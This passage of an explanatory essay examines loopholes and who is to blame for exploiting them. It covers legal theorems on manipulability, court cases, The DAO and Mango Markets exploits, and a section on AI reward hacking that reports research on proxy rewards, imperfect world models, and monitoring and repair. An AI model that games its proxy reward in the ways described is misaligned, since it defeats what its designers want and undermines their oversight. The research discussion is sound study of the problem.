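Katz and Sandroni argue that no reasonable legal system could rank options on a master list, and they use duress as an example. Suppose criminals threaten a writer with severe pain unless he helps them rob a bank. The law lets him either help or suffer the pain. If he instead has to choose between the pain and losing a manuscript, the law lets him choose either because only he is affected. On a master list, robbery would therefore tie with pain, and pain with losing the manuscript, so robbery would tie with losing the manuscript. But no sensible law lets someone rob a bank to save a manuscript. To avoid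 the contradiction, lawmakers would have to stop caring how much harm a person faces, or stop letting him choose between harms to himself.

The law is open to manipulation whether or not it allows robbery when the writer has all three options: robbing the bank, losing the manuscript or suffering pain. If the law forbids robbery, he can make it legal by getting rid of the manuscript beforehand, which leaves only robbery and pain. If it allows robbery, then adding the threat of pain has legalised a robbery that was illegal when he could only rob the bank or lose the manuscript.

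Rules can also create this problem by interacting. Suppose a fraudster sells the same land three times. The first buyer forgets to register his purchase. The second knows about the first sale but registers anyway. The third knows nothing about the first sale and registers last. The first buyer beats the second, who acted in bad faith. The second beats the third, because he registered earlier, and the third beats the first, who never registered. If a court would favour the first buyer in a dispute between all three, he can avoid losing to the third by bringing the second into the case, and it is hard to say what purpose this defeats.

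Katz and Sandroni prove that this can happen however a legal system combines its doctrines. They assume at least three options and two doctrines, and require only that the law follow the doctrines that apply to a case when they all agree. Under these conditions, every method of combining doctrines produces, for some set of doctrines, a system open to both kinds of manipulation. They call such a system "extremely manipulable", and claim that all reasonable legal systems are. Because the theorem doesn't show this for every set of doctrines, the claim also depends on their examples, which are persuasive but don't show how much harm the manipulation does.

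Lawmakers could stop Samson by denying self-defence to anyone who had an earlier chance to avoid the fight. He would then have a reason to arrange matters even earlier, and lawmakers would have to look further back. In a separate result, Katz and Sandroni prove that lawmakers can stop this from repeating only by making each act always legal or always illegal, whatever the alternatives. That would abolish self-defence and duress. Weaker rules can still reduce evasion, but they also make the law less responsive to a person's actual situation.

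### Rewards that cannot go wrong

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a comparable result for AI. It compares a true reward, which measures what a designer wants, with a proxy, the measure the designer actually uses. A policy is a complete plan of behaviour, which may include choosing between actions at random. The proxy is hackable if some policy scores higher on average than another on the true reward but lower on the proxy. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

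A hypothetical robot can either pick up litter or empty a bin, and it picks up litter with probability p. Picking up litter is worth 1 to the city and emptying the bin is worth 0, so the average true reward is p.

- If the proxy pays 2 for litter and 1 for the bin, it averages 1 + p. It rises whenever the true reward rises, so the two rewards rank every policy in the same order.
- If it pays 1 for litter and 2 for the bin, it averages 2 − p. Every change that improves the proxy makes the true result worse.
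- If it pays the same for both, it gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

There are no other possibilities. An unhackable proxy for this robot either agrees completely with the true reward or is useless.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same is true in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, as long as the available policies include a region where the robot can vary all its probabilities slightly. If two rewards are unhackable over such a set of policies and neither is constant, they must rank all the policies identically. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness.

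This standard is very demanding. Suppose the robot can pick up litter, sweep the street or stand still. These are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the city, and the proxy assigns them 3, 1 and 0, which puts them in the right order. But always sweeping has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 1, while tossing a coin between picking up litter and standing still averages 1.5 on both. Sweeping is better than the coin toss under the true reward but worse under the proxy, so the proxy is hackable, even though a robot that maximised it would pick up litter all day, as the city wants. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking.

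They also found that useful unhackable proxies exist when a robot has only a finite list of policies. If cleaning each of three rooms is equally valuable, a designer can safely reward only the attic and the bedroom. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic than both other rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the general statement of this result, which fails when the policies differ along only one dimension, as they do for the robot with two actions.

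The same paper extends the theorem to world models, which AI systems use to predict the effects of their actions. It proves that, under conditions much like those of the earlier theorem, a system with an imperfect world model can prefer a plan that is worse in reality. It also proves a limit on how serious this mistake can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most δ. If the system looks fewer than about √(ε/δ) steps ahead, the model will never rate one plan more than ε better than another when the other is in reality more than ε better. With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, that is about 100 steps. A designer who can't eliminate such mistakes can still keep them small by having the system plan fewer steps ahead.

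### When unavoidable gaps excuse the rule-maker

A rule-maker can be to blame for a particular loophole even if every rule has some loophole. Every long book probably has a misprint, but the publisher is still at fault if the author's name is wrong on the cover. These theorems do not imply that the council had to pay for rubbish from private bins. It could have excluded that rubbish by adding the words "from our public parks", and under the Hand formula the small burden of doing so would count against the council. Similarly, lenders blocked most deals like Serta's within a year, though they left other gaps open.

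Rule-makers have a better defence for leaving a loophole open when closing it would make the rule worse. Legislators could stop Samson by banning all killing, but then a woman cornered by an attacker would have to choose between death and prison. They are not at fault for refusing to pass such a ban, though they may be at fault if they never consider a narrower rule against provoking attacks. Suppose the council adds the missing words and someone then empties bins in the park to collect the contents. The council has a milder version of the same defence, because checks strict enough to stop him would also drive volunteers away.

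Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, call reward hacking a "structural inevitability". In their model, an AI system divides limited effort among many aspects of a task, and its designers measure only some of them. If the measurements influence the system at all, it puts less effort into the unmeasured aspects than the designers would want. But Wang and Huang also think designers can predict which aspects the system will favour or neglect before they release it. Their index compares the weight the system gives each aspect with the weight the designers would give it. Suppose measurement accounts for half of the system's motivation. An aspect that the reward counts at twice its true importance scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, while an unmeasured aspect scores 0.5, so the system will favour the first at the expense of the second.

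If that is right, developers who say that hacking was inevitable can't also say that it was a complete surprise. The index is seriously limited, though, because someone has to list the aspects and say how much each matters, and because it gives every unmeasured aspect the same score. It would have flagged the origin of the rubbish to the council only if someone had thought to list origin.

### From drafting to monitoring and repair

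A rule-maker who can't foresee every loophole can still limit the losses from those he misses. If the council had capped payments at 100 euros per person, the haulier would have collected 100 euros instead of 80,000. If he had delivered his 40,000 kg at 4,000 kg a week, a clerk who reviewed the totals and stopped the scheme after the second week would have limited the loss to 16,000 euros. Both precautions would have worked even if nobody had thought about private bins. If the council argues convincingly that no wording is safe, it becomes harder to excuse a scheme with no cap, no review and no way to change the terms.

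AI researchers give similar advice. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a system in a controlled setting and testing it before release. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that use a proxy to select among a model's answers, and finds that selecting more strongly by the proxy may improve the true result up to a threshold and then make it worse. Developers can stop at that threshold if they have some measure of quality besides the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that correcting a proxy with feedback can rule out hacking in Laidlaw's weaker sense of doing worse than some reference behaviour. This guarantee is weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues asked for, but closer to what most people want from a repair.

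A corrected rule should normally apply only to later deliveries. A council that changes its terms on Friday can refuse a lorry that arrives on Monday, but it needs a separate argument to take back money it paid on Thursday to someone who relied on the old terms.

### Why manipulability does not excuse the exploiter

Katz and Sandroni show that people can openly get around the law, but not that they are justified in doing so. Samson's opportunity may be an unavoidable result of letting people defend themselves, but he still chose to lure a man to his death. If no legislature could have stopped him, he deserves, if anything, more of the blame.

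A better argument from Katz is that a law with several competing aims may have no overall purpose for anyone to betray. This seems right about the three land buyers, and perhaps about Costa. It fits Samson's case badly because, although the principles behind self-defence may conflict in some cases, none of them supports arranging a killing. It fits the haulier's case even worse if the poster said "Help us clean our parks", since the council then had one obvious aim and he defeated it.

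The comparison with parliament also leaves out the residents who funded the bounty. They had no way to counter the haulier, whereas Costa's colleagues knew the procedure, had votes of their own and could have outmanoeuvred him. Katz and Sandroni also acknowledge that in voting the manipulators are the people who set the agenda, while in law they are the citizens.

Even a parliamentarian can be criticised. If someone proposed the ban on sex discrimination to sink the Civil Rights Act, we can accept that he followed the procedure and still blame him for trying to keep racial discrimination legal. Other people may contrive their circumstances for much better reasons. Katz describes a visitor from a dictatorship who criticises its government while in the United States so that he will qualify for asylum. He has removed his option of going home and living quietly, which makes this manipulation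 by contraction. But the danger he now faces is real, and he may have wanted to speak out for years. An immigration judge could disapprove of his timing and still be right to let him stay.

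## Dividing the blame and deciding what follows from it

Proving that some loophole was bound to exist seldom helps either party much, so each tends to blame the other. The council admits that its poster was careless, but says the haulier chose to empty private bins. The haulier replies that nobody would have lost any money if the council had thought about its poster. Both can be right and still share the blame.

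### Whether the haulier's choice clears the council

Lawyers call the council's argument *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "a new intervening act". The classic account is in H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, quotes their formula, under which a "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second intends "to exploit the situation created by the first" and the two are not working together.

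Those words apply to the haulier. A driver who empties the bins because his boss would sack him for refusing is not acting freely, and one who thinks the bins belong to a park is not informed. The haulier has neither excuse, so on this account the loss is his doing, not the council's.

In 2007 the House of Lords used the same reasoning to quash the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone else. The other man injected himself and died, and the Lords treated the injection as his own free decision. Du Bois-Pedain finds an addict craving his next dose a strange example of free choice. She also points out that courts have held a gunman responsible for the death of a person he used as a shield, although a police officer fired the fatal shot. The officer acted voluntarily, and carelessly enough to create civil liability. She would rather consider several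 factors, including whether the first person created the kind of risk that the rule he broke was meant to prevent.

That factor explains the main exception to Hart and Honoré's account. In the English case Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief got in. The decorator blamed the thief's free choice, but the court held him liable because people lock doors to keep thieves out. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a Hong Kong legal guide, gives the general rule that an intervention does not clear someone who had a duty to guard against it. Product liability raises a similar question when a third party exploits a flaw in a product.

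The result was different in Lamb v Camden (1981). A London council's contractors broke a water main and damaged the foundations of a house. The tenants moved out, squatters moved in, and the owner could not make the council pay for the damage the squatters did. The judges gave different reasons, but the contrast with the decorator makes sense because keeping out squatters is not why people take care around water mains.

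The council with the rubbish bounty is much more like the decorator. The terms of a cash offer need care mainly because people may claim the cash for something the council didn't want. A delivery from private bins is just what better wording should have prevented, so the haulier's free choice does not clear the council of blame. If someone had instead stolen his lorry while he queued at the depot, the careless wording would have had nothing to do with the theft.

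The council would have a better argument if the haulier's conduct had been very unlikely. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co (1970), young offenders escaped from their guards and damaged a yacht. In a passage that *Third Party Intervention in Tort* quotes, Lord Reid said that careless people cause losses every day even though someone else's deliberate act comes in between, but he thought the later act had to be very likely, not just possible. If hauliers have been ringing the depot since March to ask about private bins, the council can hardly argue that the first lorryload was unlikely.

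Responsibility must have limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) gives the example of a doctor who carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. If the resulting child commits a murder, nobody would hold the doctor responsible for it.

### Using someone else's free choice

Judges must work out afterwards what people knew and expected, which is a good reason for cautious legal rules about intervening acts. Moral blame may extend further than legal liability. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that one person can be fully to blame for what another freely decides to do.

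Blomberg compares two murders. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, shoots at him with an 80% chance of killing him, and succeeds. In the other, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of a robber called Omar, who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth because he is 80% sure that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge, and Omar freely decides to do so. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer in the second case.

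He thinks Stringer is fully to blame in both cases. We directly control only our decisions and bodily movements, and what happens next depends on the rest of the world. We still blame a gunman for the death because he intended and foresaw it, and his action caused it roughly as he expected. The same is true when Stringer moves his lips instead of his trigger finger. Omar is fully to blame as well.

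Some philosophers object that Omar is a less dependable cause of death than a bullet, since he might see a police car and go home. Blomberg answers that Stringer's responsibility depends on whether he could foresee the result, not on how many things might have prevented it. Someone who kills with an absurdly complicated machine is still responsible.

Suppose a councillor leaves the words "from our public parks" off the poster because he knows that his brother-in-law, a haulier, will notice the omission and empty the fund. On Blomberg's view, the councillor is fully to blame for the loss, even though his brother-in-law acted by his own choice and the councillor took none of the money.

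The actual council was only careless. Blomberg briefly suggests that a careless person can be responsible for someone else's free wrongdoing but less than fully to blame for it. That seems right, though his main argument relies on Stringer's intention and so doesn't prove it.

Blomberg also assumes that results can affect what we are to blame for. Suppose two cities print the same careless poster, but only one attracts a haulier. Anyone who thinks luck should not affect blame will say that both councils deserve the same criticism. The unlucky council would still be to blame, but for the poster rather than for the lost 80,000 euros.

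### Whether the council's carelessness clears the haulier

A burglar can't defend himself by pointing out that the door was unlocked. Courts are similarly strict with fraudsters, even if the victim could easily have discovered the truth. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 2002, a shipping company had falsely dated a document to make a cargo appear to have left on time. Standard Chartered Bank paid out more than $1.1 million after receiving the document, then made a false statement of its own to another bank to get the money back. The Lords refused to reduce the bank's damages because of its own conduct.

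This makes sense because trusting what someone tells you is not usually a fault, and the person who lied to you can't fairly say that it was. Reducing the damages would also encourage dishonest people to choose careless victims, because they could keep more of the money.

But these reasons apply to deception, and the haulier may not have deceived anybody. If he wrote "park litter" on his delivery notes, he can't complain that the clerk failed to check them. If he emptied the bins in front of the clerk and told no lies, the rule about fraud doesn't cover him, and the council's carelessness may count in his favour.

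English courts used to reject an injured person's claim if his own carelessness had contributed to the accident. Since 1945 they have instead been able to reduce his damages to reflect his share of responsibility, an approach Americans call comparative fault. Many American states still award nothing to a claimant who was more at fault than the defendant.

A court can hold both parties responsible. In Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The police argued that this was his own free act, but they lost because they had a duty to prevent it. The House of Lords still halved the damages. According to isurv's *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, a case note for surveyors, the Lords decided that the "fault" for which a court may reduce damages can be intentional as well as careless.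 The note adds that a wide reading of this decision might weaken the rule about fraud, but the Standard Chartered decision three years later left that rule in place.

The council's conduct may also affect what the haulier had reason to believe. If the clerk asked where the first load came from, heard "private bins" and paid anyway, the haulier could reasonably think that the council didn't mind, so he is less to blame for the second load. Carelessness he knew nothing about, such as a warning left unread in a councillor's inbox, doesn't reduce his blame in this way.

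A council that ignored such a warning may look hypocritical if it lectures the haulier about public money. But this only affects whether the council is the right body to criticise him. The residents didn't write the poster or ignore the warning, so they can criticise both the council and the haulier.

### Why blame is not a pie

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on that person, the outcome and the relationship between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. Building on an argument that Michael Zimmerman made in 1985, he uses the term "pie fallacy" for treating responsibility as a fixed total to be shared out. An example would be assuming that if the council is 30% responsible, the haulier must be 70% responsible. Kaiserman distinguishes responsibility from blame, but Blomberg rejects the pie model for blame too.

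Kaiserman illustrates this with two cases. In the first, an assassin shoots a man dead. In the second, another assassin fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the man. The first assassin does the same thing in both cases, with the same result, so it is hard to see why he should be any less responsible in the second. But if there were a fixed amount of responsibility to share, adding the second assassin would have to reduce his share.

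The argument gets harder if it takes both bullets to kill the victim. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is then only partly responsible, because each shot only contributed to the death. Zimmerman disagrees, since even a lone assassin's bullet kills only under certain conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest. Kaiserman replies that we normally treat the missing vest as part of the background and the second shot as a cause.

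Even on Kaiserman's view, the second assassin's guilt doesn't reduce the first's responsibility. The first would be responsible to the same degree if the other gun had been sitting on a shelf and fired by accident. He may also be no less to blame than if he had acted alone, since he fired to kill and didn't know he needed help.

The bounty is like the case of the tough victim, because neither the poster nor the deliveries alone would have cost the city 80,000 euros. Perhaps the council and the haulier are each only partly responsible for the loss. But the haulier would be just as responsible if a printer's error that nobody could have caught had left the missing words off the poster, so proof that the council was careless doesn't make him any less to blame.

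Reiff (2015) makes a similar point in *No Such Thing as Accident* about someone who kills an attacker to save another person. The attacker may be responsible for his own death, but this does not reduce the rescuer's responsibility for killing him.

Committees can easily make the same mistake about their own members. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring a voter's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change for the result to depend on hers. If the council approves the poster by five votes to four, N is 0 for each of the five, so each scores 1. If all nine approve it, four others would have to switch sides for one vote to decide the result, so each scores 1/5. Kaiserman thinks the measure commits the pie fallacy. A councillor who approved the wording without reading it was just as careless if her eight colleagues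 did the same.

### Who ends up with the 80,000 euros

The shares of the loss that each side bears must add up to the total, whether or not shares of blame do. The city lost 80,000 euros, and it bears any part of that the haulier doesn't repay.

Suppose we scored fault out of ten and gave the haulier seven and the council three. If a court divided the loss in proportion, the city would bear 30%, or 24,000 euros, and recover 56,000. Now suppose the council had ignored a clerk's warning, and its score rises to seven. The loss is then split equally and the haulier owes only 40,000, although he did the same thing and is no less to blame. The percentages compare the two faults but don't measure how serious either one is. People may well split blame this way in their heads, but that doesn't make it a good way to judge anyone.

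Even under the 70:30 split, the haulier keeps 24,000 euros, which oddly rewards him for finding a careless city. Comparative fault suits losses like the Anna C's flour, which nobody could give back. The haulier still has the money, so if he had no right to it, it makes more sense to order restitution, the return of an undeserved gain, which would give the city back all 80,000 euros.

The city's carelessness usually makes no difference to a claim of this kind. In Kelly v Solari, an English case from 1841, an insurer paid a widow under a policy that had lapsed because nobody had paid the premium. The directors had known this but said they had forgotten. The judges held that if the directors really had forgotten, the insurer could recover the money however careless it had been.

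| Basis of the decision | Haulier returns (euros) | City bears (euros) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The offer covered his rubbish | 0 | 80,000 |
| Comparative fault, with a 30% share for the city | 56,000 | 24,000 |
| Return of an undeserved gain | 80,000 | 0 |
| Fraud | 80,000 | 0 |

A court could also combine these approaches. Suppose the city spent another 10,000 euros on emergency cleaning because the bounty had failed. Nobody has that money now, so if the haulier committed a civil wrong, the court could reasonably divide this cost 70:30. He would return the 80,000 euros and pay 7,000 towards the cleaning.

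An honest haulier who misread the poster may owe less. If he gave 5,000 euros of the bounty to charity because he thought the money was his, many courts would order him to return only the remaining 75,000. Someone who knew he had no right to the money would have to return all of it.

### Choosing a response

The Halifax judgment's distinction between repayment and punishment is useful here too. Even if the case for punishing the haulier is doubtful, a court can still make him repay money he had no right to.

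The council should repair the offer whoever is to blame. Organisations are sometimes reluctant to repair a rule because doing so looks like admitting that the old one was bad. American federal courts try to remove this worry: if someone makes a product or a building safer after an accident, the injured person generally can't use the improvement to prove earlier carelessness. Critics of the council should likewise avoid treating a repair as proof of fault, or they will give it a reason to leave the gap open.

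Changing a rule retroactively is more troubling, because it affects people who have already relied on the old wording. The US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights forbid retroactive criminal punishment, though the Convention allows narrow exceptions. Legislatures have more freedom to change taxes retroactively.

United States v. Carlton (1994) shows how this can work. In October 1986 Congress let estates deduct half the proceeds from selling shares to a company's employee share plan. It wanted to encourage employee ownership, but didn't require the person who died to have owned the shares. In December an executor, Jerry Carlton, bought 1.5 million shares in the telecoms company MCI and sold them to its employee plan two days later. He lost about $630,000 on the shares but saved the estate about $2.5 million in tax. A year later Congress added the missing condition and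 backdated it to when the deduction began.

The Supreme Court upheld the change. It accepted that Carlton had relied on the old law, but reasoned that Congress had moved quickly to correct a mistake and that nobody has a right to an unchanging tax code. Justice Scalia agreed with the result for other reasons, but he referred to "bait-and-switch taxation", and he had a point. It seems fair to take back the tax saving, but the estate ended up about $630,000 worse off than if Carlton had never acted on the old law. A fairer amendment would have returned the estate to its original position.

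The council could also reward people who report gaps, as software companies do with "bug bounties" for security flaws. Whether this tempts the haulier depends on the other responses. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that he will have to return the 80,000 euros and pay a fine of 20,000. Ignoring his costs, using the loophole is worth an average of 0.2 × 80,000 − 0.8 × 20,000 = 0 euros, so even a 1,000-euro reward for reporting it is better. If he thinks the chance is only 10%, using it is worth 0.9 × 80,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = 70,000 euros and the reward won't interest him, though it might interest one of his drivers. The council should exclude anyone who helped to write the offer, because the reward would give them a reason to leave gaps.

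### Xu Ting and the cash machine

On a Friday in April 2006, a company upgraded the software of a cash machine in Guangzhou, China. That night a young security guard called Xu Ting, who had about 177 yuan in his account, asked the machine for 1,000. It gave him 1,000 yuan but deducted only 1 yuan from his account. By the time he stopped, he had made 171 withdrawals and taken about 175,000 yuan. The bank did not discover the fault until Monday.

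Xu exploited a malfunction rather than a loophole, but his case raises the same question about how much one party's failure should count in the other's favor.

Xu left town, and the police arrested him the following year. In November 2007 a Guangzhou court convicted him of stealing from a financial institution and sentenced him to life in prison, normally the minimum sentence for stealing that much from a bank. Many people in China were outraged. A higher court sent the case back, and in March 2008 the Guangzhou court reduced the sentence to five years. China's Supreme People's Court later approved the new sentence, as was required for one so light.

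The court still considered him a thief, but it reduced his sentence because he had decided to steal only after noticing the fault, had used his own bank card and had not damaged the machine. It thought the opportunity had arisen partly by chance and his malice was not very great. It fined him 20,000 yuan and ordered him to repay 173,826 yuan.

The faulty machine therefore greatly reduced Xu's punishment but not the amount he had to repay. That seems right, because the sudden temptation is relevant to how bad his choice was but gives him no reason to keep the bank's money. The court could reach this result without deciding what percentage of the blame belonged to the bank. Even so, five years seems long for giving in to that temptation.

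### The badminton players who tried to lose

The 2012 London Olympics used a group stage for the badminton doubles instead of a straight knockout. On 31 July the top-seeded women's pair, Yu Yang and Wang Xiaoli of China, played a South Korean pair after both pairs had already qualified for the quarter-finals. China's other pair had unexpectedly lost to Denmark that day and finished second in its group. If Yu and Wang won, they risked meeting their teammates before the final.

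They began serving into the net and hitting easy shots out. The South Koreans didn't want to win either, so they did the same, and the longest rally of the first game lasted four strokes. Later that evening another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair also tried to lose to each other. The crowd booed both matches.

The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs the next day, saying they had not used their best efforts to win and had behaved in a way that was clearly abusive or harmful to the sport. The federation was punishing people for exploiting a weakness in its own tournament. It should have seen the danger, because other sports had already had trouble with group matches. At the 1982 football World Cup, West Germany and Austria settled for a 1–0 result that sent both through and eliminated Algeria. Football's organisers responded by having the last matches in each group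 start at the same time.

Given the players' code, the federation's mistake was a poor excuse for losing on purpose, but it was a good reason to change the format. For the 2016 Olympics, the federation kept the groups but held a second draw for the runners-up, so a pair could no longer lose its last group match knowing whom it would play next.

Disqualifying the players also let the federation help some of the people they had beaten earlier in the week, by giving the empty quarter-final places to pairs that had gone out in the group stage. One of those pairs, Valeria Sorokina and Nina Vislova of Russia, won the bronze medal.

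## Applying the questions when the rule is computer code

The badminton officials could watch players serving into the net and decide that they weren't trying. When the rule is a computer program, nobody makes that kind of decision. The program pays anyone who meets its conditions, whatever its author intended. Some people, whose slogan is "code is law", conclude that the program has no purpose that an exploiter could defeat.

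The American law professor Lawrence Lessig used the phrase "code is law" in 1999 to warn that software controls what people can do online much as laws do, so the public should watch who writes it. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts later used the phrase to argue that if everyone who joins a system agrees to be bound by its program, they may do whatever the program allows. On this view, anyone who loses money through a loophole can blame the programmers, or himself for not reading the code.

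The claim mostly concerns smart contracts. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep and check together. The program can hold money and pay it out automatically, and it need not be a contract in the legal sense. If the city ran its rubbish bounty this way, it would lock the fund in a program connected to the depot's scale. The haulier would have his 80,000 euros before any clerk had looked at the lorry, and the city could stop the payment only if it had written a way to do so into the program.

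Without the part about agreement, the claim would excuse almost every theft by computer, because a thief can only do what the software allows. A bank's website, for example, allows withdrawals by anyone who types in a stolen password. The claim therefore depends heavily on what people actually agreed to.

### The DAO

In the spring of 2016, more than 11,000 people put about $150 million into a smart contract called The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization". They paid in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The DAO was meant to be an investment fund without managers, whose investors would vote on what to finance. Its published terms stated explicitly that the code was the agreement and that no other document could add to it.

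On 17 June someone exploited the fact that the contract sent the money for a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. Sending ether to another smart contract also runs that contract's program, and the attacker had written one that immediately requested another withdrawal. Suppose he was entitled to 100 ether. The DAO would pay him 100, his program would request another withdrawal, and The DAO would pay another 100 because its records still showed the old balance. Thirty rounds would give him 3,000 ether. He took about 3.6 million ether in all, worth about $50 million.

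Someone claiming to be the attacker wrote in an open letter that he had read the code, found that it rewarded this kind of withdrawal, and would take legal action against anyone who tried to seize his ether. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the letter.

The code's developers deserved much blame too. In May, researchers had listed flaws in the voting rules and called for a pause. Five days before the attack, a founder of Slock.it, the company behind the code, told investors that a newly discovered bug of this type put none of their money at risk. With $150 million at stake, the expected loss was high enough to justify almost any amount of checking.

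The DAO's own rules locked the withdrawn ether for about a month, which gave Ethereum's developers time to propose a drastic fix. On 20 July most of the people running Ethereum's software switched to a version that moved the ether into a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic. The attacker still had his coins there, though they were worth far less. Prosecutors have never charged anyone.

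Those who refused had a serious objection. People had bought ether partly because payments were supposed to be irreversible, and a majority that rescues investors once may do it again for worse reasons. But "code is law" is a weak defense of the attacker, because a rule that let him do whatever the system allowed also let Ethereum's users run different software.

### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange run by smart contracts, where people could borrow cryptocurrency against the value of what they held. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts there and used one to sell the other a huge number of contracts tied to the price of MNGO, the exchange's own token. Then he bought MNGO on the other exchanges whose prices Mango used to value the token, and its price rose more than tenfold within an hour.

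He held contracts on roughly 480 million tokens. If the price goes from 4 cents to 40, contracts on that many tokens show a paper profit of about $173 million. Mango's program counted this profit as collateral, and he withdrew about $110 million in other currencies. His second account had lost as much as the first had gained, but he abandoned it. The price of MNGO collapsed, and other users could not get their deposits back.

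Eisenberg said publicly that he had run a "highly profitable trading strategy" and used the platform as designed. Mango's token holders voted for a deal in which he returned about $67 million and they agreed not to seek his prosecution. The deal did not bind the government, and federal agents arrested him in December.

Eisenberg's lawyers argued that he had broken no law because Mango had allowed the trades, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. At a hearing in March 2024, a prosecutor had already complained about an upcoming "code is law" inference and predicted that the defence would say Mango should have seen this coming, according to notes reproduced by Inner City Press (2025). In April 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice described the case as its first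 for manipulating an open cryptocurrency market.

In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that his main reason was where the case was brought. Prosecutors have to bring a case where an essential part of the crime took place, and this case's links to New York were thin. A firm working for one of the other exchanges had staff in Manhattan who helped to identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw his tokens. The choice of location has no bearing on whether Eisenberg did wrong.

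The judge went further on wire fraud and acquitted him, because prosecutors had not proved a false statement that mattered. Mango worked automatically, with no terms of service and no notice that users had to repay what they "borrowed" or that they must not push up the price of their collateral. Using the borrowing function therefore wasn't a lie about repayment. This seems right about fraud, which is a crime of deception, but people can take things unfairly without deceiving anyone.

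The ruling also limited how far the code could protect him. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that what Mango's program allowed was relevant to his conduct on Mango, but the judge did not consider it relevant to his purchases on the other exchanges. Someone who bought MNGO there at ten times its usual price had never agreed to anything about Mango's code.

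The decision left the manipulation charge open. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to prosecute him again on the two commodities counts. Civil suits by two federal regulators were also still pending, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. In November 2026, another judge in the same court relied on his acquittal for wire fraud.

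### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

That judge, Jessica Clarke, was hearing the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT. In April 2023 they took about $25 million from other traders in 12 seconds. The traders were using sandwich bots, programs that watch the public queue of Ethereum transactions for a large purchase. A bot buys the same token just before the purchase and sells it right after, once the purchase has pushed up the price. If the price goes from $1.00 to $1.05, the bot earns 5 cents a token, and the buyer pays more than he otherwise would have.

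Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its record every 12 seconds, and a computer called a validator proposes each block. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost to obtain a ready-made block. An intermediary called a relay hides the contents until the validator has signed a commitment to the block, because the validator's owner could otherwise take advantage of the bots' trades.

BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* describes how the brothers got around this. They placed eight purchases in the queue as bait when their own validator was due to propose a block, and then deliberately signed the commitment wrongly. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* explains that they had filled two important fields with zeros, so the block could never be valid, but the relay didn't check those fields. Once the relay released the contents, the brothers made a block of their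 own that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales. The bots bought at inflated prices and were left with nearly worthless tokens. The network automatically fined the brothers' validator about 1 ether, then worth less than $2,000.

Their trial in the autumn of 2025 lasted almost four weeks. A prosecutor told the jury that "you can't tell a lie and deceive people to get their money," on Ethereum or anywhere else. The defence replied that the brothers had outsmarted other traders in a risky, unregulated market. The two sides also disagreed about what the brothers had to know to be guilty. Prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty "even if they didn't know" they were breaking the law, DL News reported. The jurors could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial on 7 November. One juror said afterwards that they had struggled to find the right legal standard, according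 to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*.

Prosecutors wanted a retrial, but on 16 November 2026 Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) sets out her reasons. The bait promised the bots nothing. Prosecutors had not shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block, since it could equally mean that the validator would either propose the block or pay the penalty. She contrasted the brothers' conduct with spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing can be fraud because regulated markets have rules against it, so an order there gives a false impression of demand. Ethereum had no terms of use that bound the brothers, and other people's expectations about how it should work were not promises the brothers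 had made.

This protects fair notice. Prosecutors had relied on an idea of how an "honest validator" behaves. Protos' *Code is Law* mentions a concern at Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, that the government would end up writing its own code of conduct for validators.

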